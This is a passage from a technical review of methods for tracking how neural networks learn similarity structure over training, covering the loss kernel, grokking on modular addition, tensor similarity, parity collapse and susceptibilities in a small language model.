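$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla\bar L_B(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\xi_t$$

The first term in the brackets lowers the loss, as in ordinary training. The second pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. The last term, random noise ξ scaled by the step size ε, stops the weights from settling. If the steps are small enough and the process runs long enough, the weights it visits follow the localised posterior. For the image network, Adam and colleagues started 15 such chains at the checkpoint, discarded the first 100 steps of each, and computed the loss on every image in the probe set at each of the next 500 steps, for a total of 7,500 sampled weight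 settings.

### From losses to similarities

The loss kernel K is the covariance of two inputs' losses over the sampled weights, and its normalised form R is their correlation:

$$K(z,z')=\mathrm{Cov}\big[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(z';w)\big],\qquad R(z,z')=\frac{K(z,z')}{\sqrt{K(z,z)\,K(z',z')}}$$

Suppose there are only four sampled weight settings, and three images have the following losses:

| Weight setting | Image A | Image B | Image C |
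|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Image A has an average loss of 0.5 and deviates from it by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Image B has the same deviations from its own average of 0.4, so R between A and B is 1. Image C deviates from its average by 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying these by A's deviations and adding the products gives −0.03 + 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.03 = 0, so R between A and C is 0.

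The losses of A and C aren't independent, though. C's loss is high whenever A's is either very low or very high, and a correlation can't detect such a relationship. A value of 0 therefore doesn't prove that two inputs are unrelated. A value slightly above 0 may be noise. With 7,500 independent draws, the estimate for an unrelated pair would typically be off by about 0.01. The real error is probably larger, because successive weight settings in a chain resemble each other. Adam and colleagues report that the quality of the correlations depends considerably on the number of draws.

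The loss kernel is built from losses, so it depends on each image's label as well as its content. Adam and colleagues trained an image network on data that included 1,000 images with random wrong labels. These images formed their own cluster, although their contents had nothing special in common. When the network's weights were disturbed, the variance of their losses was also about twice that of correctly labelled images (2.14 against 1.11 on average). This is probably because memorising a wrong label requires very precise weights, which even a small disturbance spoils. A new cluster at a later checkpoint may therefore be a group of memorised examples rather than a category the network has learned.

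### A weighted form of gradient similarity

For small disturbances, the loss kernel is closely related to the gradient kernel. If the weights change by a small amount Δw, an input's loss changes by about g·Δw, where g is the gradient of that loss. The covariance of two losses is then approximately

$$K(z,z')\approx g^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma\,g',\qquad \Sigma\approx(H+\gamma I)^{-1}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the sampled weights and I is the identity matrix. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, derive the second approximation for a checkpoint at a local minimum of the loss. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction, here multiplied by nβ. Where the loss curves steeply, the sampled weights can hardly move, so differences between gradients in those directions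 count for little.

For example, a network might have two weights, with a curvature of 99 along the first and 0 along the second. If γ is 1, the first weight has a variance of 1/100 and the second a variance of 1. Two inputs with loss gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) are nearly identical by plain gradient similarity, with a cosine of 0.98, but unrelated under the loss kernel, because the variance-weighted product of their gradients is 10 × 10/100 − 1 × 1 = 0.

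If γ rises to 10,000, the pull towards the checkpoint outweighs the curvature. Both weights then vary almost equally, and R returns to 0.98. With a strong enough Gaussian, the normalised loss kernel is therefore nearly the cosine between loss gradients, so sampling adds little.

Larger disturbances add terms that compare the curvatures of the two losses. These terms may matter most in a network that fits its data almost perfectly, because the gradients of its individual losses are close to zero.

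### Addition and division in one network

Adam and colleagues first tested the loss kernel on a two-layer transformer trained on two unrelated tasks, addition and division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, only the remainder after division by 97 counts, so 50 + 60 is 13, and 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98 leaves a remainder of 1. They gave each task its own set of tokens and trained the network until it got every training example right.

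If the network solves addition and division with separate sets of weights, the covariance between an addition loss and a division loss should be zero. The total loss is then the sum of a part that depends only on the addition weights and a part that depends only on the division weights. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the low-loss factor splits into two factors, one for each set of weights. The Gaussian splits in the same way because it is a product of one factor per weight. The sampled addition weights are therefore independent of the sampled division weights, so losses that depend on different sets can move together only by chance.

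The probe set had 10,000 inputs, half from each task. A UMAP plot based on the distances 1 − R showed two large clusters, one for each task, and a small third cluster of divisions with a dividend of zero, which always have the answer zero. Covariances between inputs from different tasks were close to zero, while many between inputs from the same task were much larger. Adam and colleagues also reduced each input's loss changes to a single number, the input's position along the direction of greatest variation. This number separated the tasks with a ROC-AUC of 0.931, meaning that it put a randomly chosen addition and a randomly chosen division in the right order 93.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

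The result agrees with the prediction but doesn't confirm that the network has separate mechanisms. Adam and colleagues say they don't understand how the network works well enough to tell, and they doubt that networks generally keep different mechanisms in entirely separate weights. The separate tokens also made the test easier to pass. Each token has its own input and output weights, so some of the separation could exist before the network has learned any arithmetic. Applying the same procedure to the untrained network would show how much.

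### ImageNet and the problem of shared labels

The loss kernel can group images by label before a network has learned anything. Adam and colleagues could recover image labels perfectly after running SGLD for 10 steps on an untrained network. This works because SGLD adds noise to the last layer's class weights. A random change to the "tabby cat" weights raises or lowers the tabby score of many images at once, so the losses of all images labelled as tabby cats move together.

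The main experiment used Inception-v1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and a probe set of 10,000 images held out from training. The UMAP plots omit links between images with the same label, so that a shared label alone could not make two images neighbours. The full correlation matrix still contains those pairs, so its strong similarity within classes is partly due to sampling noise. Similarity between different classes is better evidence of what the network has learned.

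The picture of the trained network separates animals from things, with fruit and vegetables between them. The animal area has regions for dogs, primates, birds and insects, and the area for things has regions for musical instruments and vehicles. Some images with highly correlated losses come from unrelated categories but share a texture such as fluffy fur, a round shape, or a layout such as a cluttered room.

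To measure agreement with the WordNet hierarchy, Adam and colleagues took each image's 30 nearest neighbours, leaving out those with the same label. They calculated lift, the ratio of how often neighbours share a category to how often random pairs do. If 10 per cent of random pairs share a category at some level and 30 per cent of neighbours do, the lift at that level is 3. The lift exceeded 1, was greater for images with more specific labels, and peaked at intermediate levels. Lift has to be low near the top of the hierarchy because almost any two images share a very broad category.

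### The checkpoint series

Adam and colleagues also computed the loss kernel at several points during the training of an Inception-v1 network and drew each one with the same UMAP settings:

| Training step | Appearance of the picture |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no structure, apart from a few outliers |
| 710 | A rough gradient from animals to things |
| 1,388 | The first clear clusters, including dogs |
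| 3,290 | Many subgroups that have become distinct |
| 5,298 | Well-defined groups that follow the WordNet hierarchy |

This is the order of progressive differentiation, which arose in the linear network because broad distinctions were the strongest in the data. The early cluster of dogs may have a similar explanation, because more than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds.

However, neither the main text nor the appendix quantifies this order. It is visible only in the UMAP pictures, and UMAP can distort both the sizes of clusters and the distances between them. Adam and colleagues calculated the WordNet lift for the trained network but not for the earlier checkpoints. They also set no threshold for when a cluster counts as present, so the steps are those at which a group is visible in a published picture. The gradient from animals to things could have appeared at any time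 in the first 710 steps.

A researcher could use the same matrices to date the broad split and the dog cluster properly. For the broad split, they could subtract the average R between animals and things from the average R between animals of different classes. For the dog cluster, they could subtract the average R between dogs and other animals from the average R between dogs of different breeds. The onset of each would be the first checkpoint where the difference crosses a fixed threshold, and repeating the sampling with fresh noise would show how uncertain that onset is.

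Even with such dates, the series would not show whether similarity changed before performance did, because Adam and colleagues don't plot accuracy over training alongside the pictures. As with the class similarities, a useful comparison would need accuracy on both broad categories and individual classes.

### How the localisation setting changes the picture

The same network can appear to group images by colour or by meaning, depending on γ. Adam and colleagues sorted the images by average colour and calculated the lift for colour as they had for WordNet categories. At a γ of 100, which would let each weight vary by about 0.1 if the loss were flat, neighbours shared a colour unusually often, and blue images had noticeably low correlations with orange ones. As γ increased, colour mattered less and WordNet categories mattered much more.

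The choice of γ matters less at higher values. The kernel stabilised, as measured with CKA, between a γ of 900 and 1,500, and Adam and colleagues conclude that it is robust there. The chains also converged faster, as expected from a stronger pull towards the checkpoint. But the kernel may be stable at high values because it is approaching the plain cosine of loss gradients, which doesn't depend on γ. Computing that cosine for the same images would show whether the sampling still contributes anything.

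Keeping γ fixed across a checkpoint series doesn't fully solve the problem. The weights and the curvature of the loss change during training, so a disturbance of 0.016 may be severe at one checkpoint and negligible at another. A gradual shift from colour to category could therefore come partly from the measure. This explanation is less likely if the shift appears at about the same step with several values of γ.

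The computing time makes such repetition difficult. The ImageNet kernel took three hours on four A100 GPUs. Most of the work is evaluating 10,000 images at each of 7,500 weight settings, or 75 million evaluations, whereas comparing activations needs only 10,000. Adam and colleagues describe this as a one-time computation, which is true for a finished network. A series of 100 checkpoints would take about 300 hours on the same hardware, and using three values of γ would triple that.

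### Sampling around an unfinished network

Most checkpoints are not at a minimum of the loss. The localised posterior's first factor favours low loss, so a chain started at an early checkpoint tends to move downhill away from it, much as training would. With the ImageNet settings and little curvature, the centre of the sampled weights moves by 20/4,000 = 0.005 times the length of the gradient of the average loss. If that gradient is longer than about 3, the shift exceeds the standard deviation of 0.016. The kernel then describes weights the network doesn't yet have, so a cluster could seem to form earlier than it did.

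An SGLD chain that is still descending can also make unrelated inputs look similar. If the losses of two unrelated inputs both fall from 2 to 1 while SGLD is running, their correlation will be near 1 simply because the network is still improving on both. Discarding the first steps of each chain helps only if the descent finishes within those steps.

Researchers who estimate network complexity with the same kind of sampling have run into these problems. They compare the average loss of the sampled weights with the checkpoint's loss, so the estimate becomes negative if the chain finds lower loss. *The Local Learning Coefficient* warns that this can happen when a checkpoint is not near a minimum. It suggests smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ, but shorter chains may explore too little, and too large a γ can outweigh the loss. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy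 Model of Superposition* (2023), some chains dropped into a different kind of solution. Smaller steps reduced the problem but required longer sampling.

The loss kernel lacks even this warning sign, because a covariance computed from drifting weights looks like any other, so it is worth checking how the average loss changes along each chain. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) recommends plotting the running estimate for each chain, which can reveal chains that diverge, fail to settle or escape. *From Global to Local* (2025) finds that plain SGLD can give plausible but wrong results without obvious warning. A variant that adapts the step size for each weight was more stable at checkpoints during training, and it failed visibly when its steps were too large, returning NaNs.

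Kreer and colleagues, who include all three loss kernel authors, reply that the covariance is defined at any checkpoint. Older methods that invert the Hessian assume the model is at a minimum. Lee and colleagues make the same argument, and in a small linear network they found that covariances measured throughout training followed a pattern similar to the effects of retraining without an example. Kreer and colleagues concede that accurate sampling is difficult and that nobody yet knows how best to choose the settings, especially for language models. They regard this as a fault of the sampler that better algorithms could correct without changing the definition.

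This answers the objection that the measure makes no sense away from a minimum. However, the measured value may still reflect lower-loss weights rather than the checkpoint, because the localised posterior itself puts more probability on those weights, and even a perfect sampler would reproduce that shift.

The difficulty may be greater in large language models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined this type of sampling in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They were estimating complexity, not the loss kernel, but both depend on the same kind of localised posterior. With standard settings, the sampled weights moved by several times their own size and the model's predictions changed. When they made the localisation strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the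 Gaussian, not the shape of the loss. In that case, the loss kernel is close to plain gradient similarity, which a researcher can compute directly without running any chains. Their alternative was to disturb one component of the model at a time and restrict the samples to a region where the predictions stayed the same.

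## Modular addition and parity

Modular addition and parity have exact rules and so few possible inputs that a researcher can test every one. The finished similarity structure is therefore known, and the researcher can search earlier checkpoints for it. By contrast, nobody can write down an exact rule for telling a dog from a cat, so nobody knows exactly which similarities an image network should learn. The loss kernel's test on addition and division used the same kind of arithmetic, but only on a finished network.

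### Grokking and the circle of numbers

In a typical experiment, a network receives two numbers between 0 and 112 and has to give the remainder of their sum after division by 113. It trains on perhaps 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon gets every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stays near chance, just under 1 per cent. Thousands of steps later, its accuracy on these unseen pairs climbs to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues first described this late rise, called grokking, in 2022.

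To answer unseen pairs, the network has to treat pairs whose sums have the same remainder alike. It can do so by placing each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Since adding 113 adds a whole number of turns, 50 + 100 ends up in the same direction as 37. The network can score each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between a + b and c, which is largest when c is correct.

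On such a circle, the similarity of two numbers depends only on their difference. At frequency 14, consecutive numbers are about 45 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.71, while numbers that differ by 8 almost coincide, with a cosine of 0.998. One circle therefore barely separates the correct answer from one that is off by 8. The main network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the average score of that wrong answer falls to 0.28.

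If the five circles are equally large, the cosine between the embeddings of two numbers that differ by 8 is the same average. So neighbours on one circle are not especially similar overall, and a clustering rule would probably find few clusters. A better test for this task is whether all pairs of numbers with the same difference are about equally similar.

### When does the circle form?

One early answer was that the similarity structure forms together with the ability to generalize. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) started with a small network that adds the embeddings of its two input numbers and passes only the sum to later layers. Suppose the network has learned from a training example that 6 + 8 is 14, but 5 + 9 was not in its training data. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same vector as those of 6 and 8, the later layers receive the same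 input for both pairs and must give the same, correct answer. Liu and colleagues counted how many of the possible matches of this kind the embeddings contained. They could also predict the network's accuracy fairly well from the embeddings.

They then trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and plotted the two directions in which its embeddings varied most. The plot showed no structure while the network was accurate only on its training pairs. A circle appeared when the network reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs. But they warned that such plots can miss structure. When they projected the untrained embeddings onto the main directions of the final ones, they found that some of the necessary structure was already there.

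Nanda and colleagues found that much of the solution forms earlier. They worked out how their finished one-layer transformer adds numbers, then tested each earlier checkpoint for parts of that mechanism. To calculate what they call restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the network's output that belong to the sum at the five frequencies the finished network uses, and measured how well those parts predict the answer. For excluded loss, they removed those five frequencies and measured how well the rest of the output predicts the answers to the training pairs. Removing the frequencies should do little harm if the network is still memorising.

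They divide training into three phases:

| Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorises its training pairs, and the final frequencies play no part |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stay flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly, and the weights shrink sharply |

In the second phase, the network gradually builds the circular solution, but its accuracy on unseen pairs barely changes. In the third, weight decay removes the remaining memorised solution, which presumably had outweighed the circular one on unseen pairs.

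The two accounts are compatible. Nanda and colleagues also measured how concentrated the embeddings are on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones, and this measure rose sharply only in the third phase, when the test loss fell. For example, suppose each number's embedding has a circular part of length 1 and a part of length 3 that is unique to that number and at right angles to everything else. Two neighbours on the circle then have a cosine of only about 0.1. When weight decay removes the unique parts, the cosine rises to nearly 1, although the circle hasn't changed. A researcher who tracks the similarity matrix would therefore date the circle's emergence to the clean-up phase, thousands of epochs later than one who knows the final frequencies.

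However, knowing the final frequencies requires a fully trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Researchers can use these measures to explain a sudden rise in ability, but can't easily use them to predict one. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when the rise will come.

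### Later evidence on the timing

In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) looked for the circle without using the final frequencies. They used persistent homology, which connects every pair of embeddings closer than a threshold distance and then gradually raises the threshold. If the points form a ring, a loop appears once neighbours connect and lasts until the connections fill in the middle. A loop that lasts over a wider range of thresholds indicates a clearer ring.

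In transformers learning addition modulo 197, the score for the longest-lasting loop stayed near 0.08 while the networks memorised the training pairs, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as they began to answer unseen pairs correctly. Both changes happened around steps 15,000 to 20,000 with 30 per cent of the pairs used for training, and around steps 35,000 to 45,000 with 20 per cent. The loop did not develop when enough training labels were shuffled to prevent grokking. Checkpoints were 500 steps apart, so it would be hard to see if one change came slightly before the other.

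*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* puts the first structure even earlier than Nanda and colleagues do. Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97. In most hidden neurons, the weights for the numbers 0 to 96 alternated regularly between a high and a low value, with a frequency and a starting point (phase) for each neuron. Swaroop replaced each neuron's weights with perfect waves of the same frequency and phase, then tested the modified networks on unseen pairs. They already reached substantial accuracy at checkpoints where the original networks had only just learned their training pairs and scored almost nothing on unseen ones.

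Networks that never grokked after training with 30 per cent wrong labels scored 0.40 per cent on unseen pairs, while their idealised versions scored 95.8 per cent. The original weights therefore contained the frequencies and phases needed for a solution. This doesn't show that the networks were using them, because idealising a network also removes everything that interfered. Swaroop's conclusion that grokking "sharpens an algorithm already encoded during memorization" is plausible for these small networks if "encoded" means only that the weights contained those frequencies and phases.

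Some early signals can be measured without knowing the solution. For addition modulo 37, *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) reports that a general measure of the geometry of a network's outputs changes before accuracy on unseen pairs rises. Some reorganisation therefore comes first on this task, but whether a similarity measure detects it depends on how much weight the measure gives to the memorised part.

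### Comparing whole networks with tensor similarity

The measures so far depend on a known solution, a chosen layer or a sample of inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid all three by using networks whose outputs are polynomials. Their basic layer, called bilinear, computes two sets of weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies each sum in one set by its counterpart in the other. Each output is a sum of terms such as 3x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are inputs. The coefficients of these terms fully determine the network's output for any input.

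Tensor similarity compares two such networks, f and g, through their average agreement over random inputs x, whose entries are independent and follow a standard bell curve:

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x)\cdot g(x)\,]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)\|^2}}$$

For polynomials, the averages follow exactly from the weights, so there is no need to sample inputs. The score is 1 only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's for every input. Reordering neurons doesn't change the score.

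Suppose one checkpoint computes x₁x₂ and a later one computes x₁x₂ + x₁x₃. If x₃ is zero in every probe input, the two checkpoints give identical outputs on the probe set, so comparing them there shows no change. Their tensor similarity is 1/√2 (about 0.71), because it is computed over the whole input space, where x₃ varies freely.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a network that reads house numbers to show why this can matter. They continued its training on images in which a small black diamond always meant "9". The network learned this backdoor, but its outputs on ordinary images hardly changed. They then measured how much more similar checkpoints were to others from the same side of the change in training than to those from the other side. The difference was 0.09 for outputs on ordinary images and 0.24 for tensor similarity, which needed no images. It was largest, at 0.62, for outputs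 on images with the diamond, but only someone who already knows about the diamond can make that comparison.

For modular addition, they trained a single bilinear layer on sums modulo 113 for 100,000 steps and computed the tensor similarity between all pairs of saved checkpoints. In the resulting table, checkpoints that compute similar functions form three blocks along the diagonal, which they identify as initialisation, memorisation and the converged solution. Tensor similarity shows that the network kept reorganising after its accuracy on unseen pairs had jumped to 100 per cent, whereas the restricted loss showed change before the ability appeared. The network's frequencies settled only near the end of training, when the loss also reached its lowest level. These late changes don't affect accuracy, because the right answer already has the highest score.

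Tensor similarity compares checkpoints, so its three blocks are periods of training rather than clusters of inputs. It doesn't measure which numbers or pairs of numbers the network treats as alike. Restricting it to one output at a time does show which answer changed. The same formula could also compare two outputs at a single checkpoint, which would come closer to a similarity matrix.

A drawback of covering the whole input space is that tensor similarity falls even when a change affects only inputs that never occur. In modular addition, a valid input is a list of 226 numbers in which exactly two are 1 and the others are 0, but the random inputs in the definition include infinitely many lists that never occur. In a separate test on nine kinds of data, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs in eight. In the ninth, one input always had the same extreme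 value, which left many weights irrelevant to the answer, and the correlation fell to 0.61.

In the second test of training over time, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention and about 2.9 million parameters on roughly 3.9 billion tokens of text. They saved 101 checkpoints, spaced most closely at the start of training. Older measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several blocks of checkpoints with sharp borders between them.

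It is less clear what happened at those borders. The model's score for predicting the ends of common short token sequences, used as a rough guide to change, kept changing through most of training. That supports the paper's view that the older measures missed something, but it doesn't match particular borders with particular abilities. Some of the blocks could also come from changes that matter only for inputs that no text produces. The method is limited to polynomial networks, which excludes most current language models.

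### Parity and the 32 lists of answers

Ma trained a small transformer to compute parity on 11-bit strings. At each position, the network must output whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. There are only 2,048 such strings, so Ma could record the network's answers for all of them at every checkpoint.

The analysis cuts each string after its fifth bit, giving 32 possible beginnings and 64 possible endings. For each beginning, Ma lists the network's answers for all 64 endings. These 32 lists are the "conditional functions" that the study clusters.

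A network that has learned parity gives the same list of answers for every beginning with an even number of ones, and the opposite list for every beginning with an odd number. For example, with two-bit beginnings and one-bit endings, the answers for the endings 0 and 1 are "even, odd" after 00 and "odd, even" after 01. Ma removes this difference by reversing answers according to a fixed rule, so that opposite lists become identical. For a perfect network, all 32 beginnings then form a single cluster.

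The single cluster means that the network applies the same rule after all the beginnings. A single cluster of activations would instead mean that the network can't tell the beginnings apart. Without the reversal, the perfect network would have two clusters.

### Losing the rule and finding it again

Ma trained 30 networks on 1,280 examples each, which included 963 different strings. Accuracy is the share of unseen strings for which the network gets every position right. It often collapsed after first exceeding 80 per cent. The analysis covers the 24 runs in which it fell below 50 per cent by epoch 220. Ma calls the first checkpoint where it fell below 50 per cent the retreat, and the last checkpoint before that with at least 80 per cent the last-high. The recovery is the first checkpoint after the retreat that reaches 80 per cent again. Ma had a saved recovery checkpoint for 20 of the runs.

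Ma illustrates an event in which all 32 beginnings were in one cluster at the last-high and spread over eight at the retreat. The splitting, measured by the conditional entropy described earlier and averaged over the last four positions in the string, was 1.85 bits. Eight equal clusters would have given 3 bits, and 1.85 bits corresponds to between three and four equal clusters, so the split was uneven or weaker at some positions.

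In all 24 runs, the beginnings split more during the collapse than during the control interval, an equally long stretch of high accuracy. The main patterns in the lists also changed more.

Two averages over the 20 runs that recovered summarise the whole sequence. The first is the effective number of distinct patterns among the lists, which is 1 when any two lists are identical or opposite. The second is the match with the correct parity rule, where 1 is perfect.

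| | Last-high | Retreat | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of patterns | 1.30 | 2.70 | 1.38 |
| Match with the correct rule | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

At the recovery, most of the clusters merged again, but the networks didn't return to exactly the same answers they had given at the last-high. Ma compared the complete tables of answers from these two points for four positions in each of the 20 runs, and none of the 80 pairs matched perfectly. Ma's companion paper, *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026), reports that for the output at the end of the string, two checkpoints from one run that are only 10 to 25 epochs apart can agree about as little as two separate runs.

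In the linear network, a split meant that the network had learned a finer distinction, such as the one between a dog and a cat, but here a split accompanied a loss of ability. Dogs and cats do have different properties, whereas the parity rule is the same after every beginning, so a network that split the beginnings was making distinctions that don't exist in the task. Someone who only counted clusters would have mistaken the collapse for progress. For natural data, where nobody knows the correct grouping, the obvious check is accuracy on the inputs involved.

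The collapse happened too quickly to tell whether the split or the loss of accuracy came first. Ma looked at the four epochs ending at the retreat, and about 80 to 90 per cent of the total change in the organisation of the lists came in the last epoch.

### Does the regrouping come first when the rule is learned?

A network can also have few patterns when it can't do the task. At epoch 20, the networks' effective number of patterns averaged 1.89, and they answered only 1.2 per cent of unseen strings correctly. The effective number rose as they learned, then fell to 1.40 when they passed 80 per cent accuracy. Networks trained on 64 examples never reached that accuracy. By the time they had memorised their examples, they had a median of 8 patterns and answered 5 per cent of unseen strings correctly.

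Ma tested the order in a more controlled way with 25 of these memorising networks. One copy of each continued training with 1,216 new examples, and another with 1,216 repeats of old ones. The copies with new examples showed merging patterns by update 5, a better match with the rule by update 200 and higher accuracy by update 400, which is the sequence mentioned earlier. At update 25, they got only 1.5 per cent of the added examples right, about the same as for strings they never trained on, so they had reorganised before learning the new examples.

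But the first of these changes wasn't yet progress towards parity. At update 25, the copies with new examples were about 4 percentage points less accurate than those with repeats, and their match with the rule hadn't detectably improved. They may have just been losing their memorised answers. The better match at update 200 is stronger evidence that useful similarity came before accuracy.

Part of that later gap may arise because Ma counts a whole string as wrong if any position is wrong. Suppose a network guesses the last four positions and gets the rest right. If its accuracy on each of the four then rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and its errors are independent, the share of fully correct strings rises only from about 6 to 13 per cent. Scoring each position separately would probably show the improvement sooner.

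### How far these tasks resemble natural data

Grokking occurs only under rather special conditions. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 20 per cent of the pairs and reports that the delay disappears with larger shares. The limit depends on the network, since Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues still saw a delay with 60 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also found that training and test losses fall together when there is enough data. Most networks in these experiments train repeatedly on the same few thousand examples, whereas a language model may see most of its text only once or a few times. A long period of pure memorisation is therefore less likely in a language model, at least for common patterns.

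Parity is also unusual, because changing any one bit reverses the correct answer. The most similar strings therefore always have opposite labels. By contrast, two nearly identical photographs usually show the same thing, so a network can build on their similarity from the start. Ma expects the same sequence of changes in other learners but has tested this only on parity, with one type of network and 11-bit strings.

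Attempts to move from arithmetic to images have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues produced grokking on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by choosing suitable training settings. When Tang and colleagues applied their loop measure to MNIST, the results were more diffuse and harder to interpret, which is expected if digits don't lie on a single circle.

Some words have the structure of modular addition. The days of the week repeat in a cycle of seven, so four days after Friday is Tuesday. A researcher using the days of the week as a probe set could therefore look for a circle as well as a cluster. The cluster would show that a model groups the days together, and the circle would show that it has also learned their order.

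## A small language model measured by its attention heads

Ordinary text contains small regularities that a researcher can define exactly, though it doesn't follow a single exact rule the way modular addition does. One regularity is that unusual pairs of words tend to repeat, so when the first word of an earlier pair comes up again, the second is a good guess for the next word. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, track this regularity and several others through the training of a very small language model. The title compares training to the growth of an embryo, whose cells biologists sort by gene activity at successive ages.

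The model has about 3 million parameters and trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. It has two layers with eight attention heads each. An attention head is a part of the network that, at each position in a text, gathers information from earlier positions. Unlike most language models, this one has no layers of another kind between its attention layers. Earlier studies had worked out what several of its 16 heads do, so Wang and colleagues can check a new similarity measure against those findings.

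### Sixteen numbers for each token

The measure, called susceptibility, comes from *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It describes how one part of a network would respond if a certain token became slightly more frequent after a certain context. Measuring this directly would mean changing the training text and refitting the network, but Baker and colleagues prove that a covariance gives the same answer for very small changes in the text. They estimate the covariance by sampling weights near the checkpoint with SGLD, as Adam and colleagues do for the loss kernel.

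For a head C and a token y that follows a context x, the susceptibility is

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\,L(w)-L(w^*),\;\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\,\big]$$

where L is the average loss over all text, ℓ is the loss on this one token, and w* is the checkpoint's weights. Only the weights of head C vary, while all others keep their trained values.

Suppose there are only four sampled settings of a head's weights, with the following losses:

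| Weight setting | Average loss | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Token A has a susceptibility of −0.0125. Disturbing the head harms the prediction of A twice as much as it harms predictions in general, so the head probably helps to predict A, which Baker and colleagues call expression. Token B has a susceptibility of +0.025 because the model predicts it better when the head is disturbed, which they call suppression.

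The formula compares each token with the average, so a positive susceptibility can mean that a head makes a token harder to predict, or only that it improves the prediction less than usual. Token C's susceptibility is +0.0125, even though its loss doesn't react to the head at all. Both studies subtract each head's mean over all tokens before their analysis, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity, since that mean is already close to zero if the tokens are a fair sample of the text.

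The model has 16 heads, so each token, taken in its context, gets 16 numbers, the coordinates of a point in 16-dimensional space. Two tokens count as similar if their points are close together, which happens when each head helps about equally with both. Wang and colleagues did this for 260,000 tokens, 20,000 from each of 13 kinds of text, including computer code, patents and court opinions. Like the loss kernel but unlike activations, the measure depends on the token that actually came next, which isn't part of the model's input when it makes its prediction.

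Baker and colleagues also checked that simpler measures don't give the same information. Susceptibilities barely correlated with a token's own loss, or with the change in that loss when they removed the head. The same token could have a positive susceptibility in one context and a negative one in another.

### Where the four checkpoints come from

Wang and colleagues show the model at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. The first three are boundaries between stages that *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* identified in the same model, and the last is almost at the end of training.

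The stages come from the local learning coefficient, which measures how many directions in weight space the data constrain. Near a checkpoint, the weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher form a region. As ε gets smaller, the region's volume shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ, where λ is the coefficient. If a network has two weights, u and v, and the loss rises as u² + v², the region is a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the loss instead rises as (u + v)². Changes in u and v can then cancel out, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. A higher coefficient means that more directions affect the loss, so researchers read it as a measure of complexity.

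Estimates at many checkpoints form a curve, and the stage boundaries are the points where it turns. The boundaries therefore don't depend on a measure of ability or on which tokens the model treats as alike. But they aren't fully independent of the susceptibilities, because both rely on the same kind of sampling. A head's susceptibility is also approximately the rate at which that head's own coefficient changes as a token becomes more frequent.

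Wang and colleagues describe the cloud of points using principal component analysis. The first component, PC1, is the direction in which the points differ most, and PC2 is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. Along PC1, the values for nearly all heads rise or fall together. Tokens that most heads help to predict lie at one end, and tokens with positive values in most heads lie at the other. PC1 accounts for 98.8 per cent of the variation at step 900 and 95.2 per cent at the end of training, so the cloud is always long and thin, and everything else the model learns to distinguish has to show up in the remaining few per cent.

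Wang and colleagues drew the cloud with UMAP and coloured each token by type, such as the start of a word, the end of a word, a number or a bracket:

| Step | What the model learns in the stage that ends here | The picture |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | Common pairs of tokens | Thin, with the types mixed |
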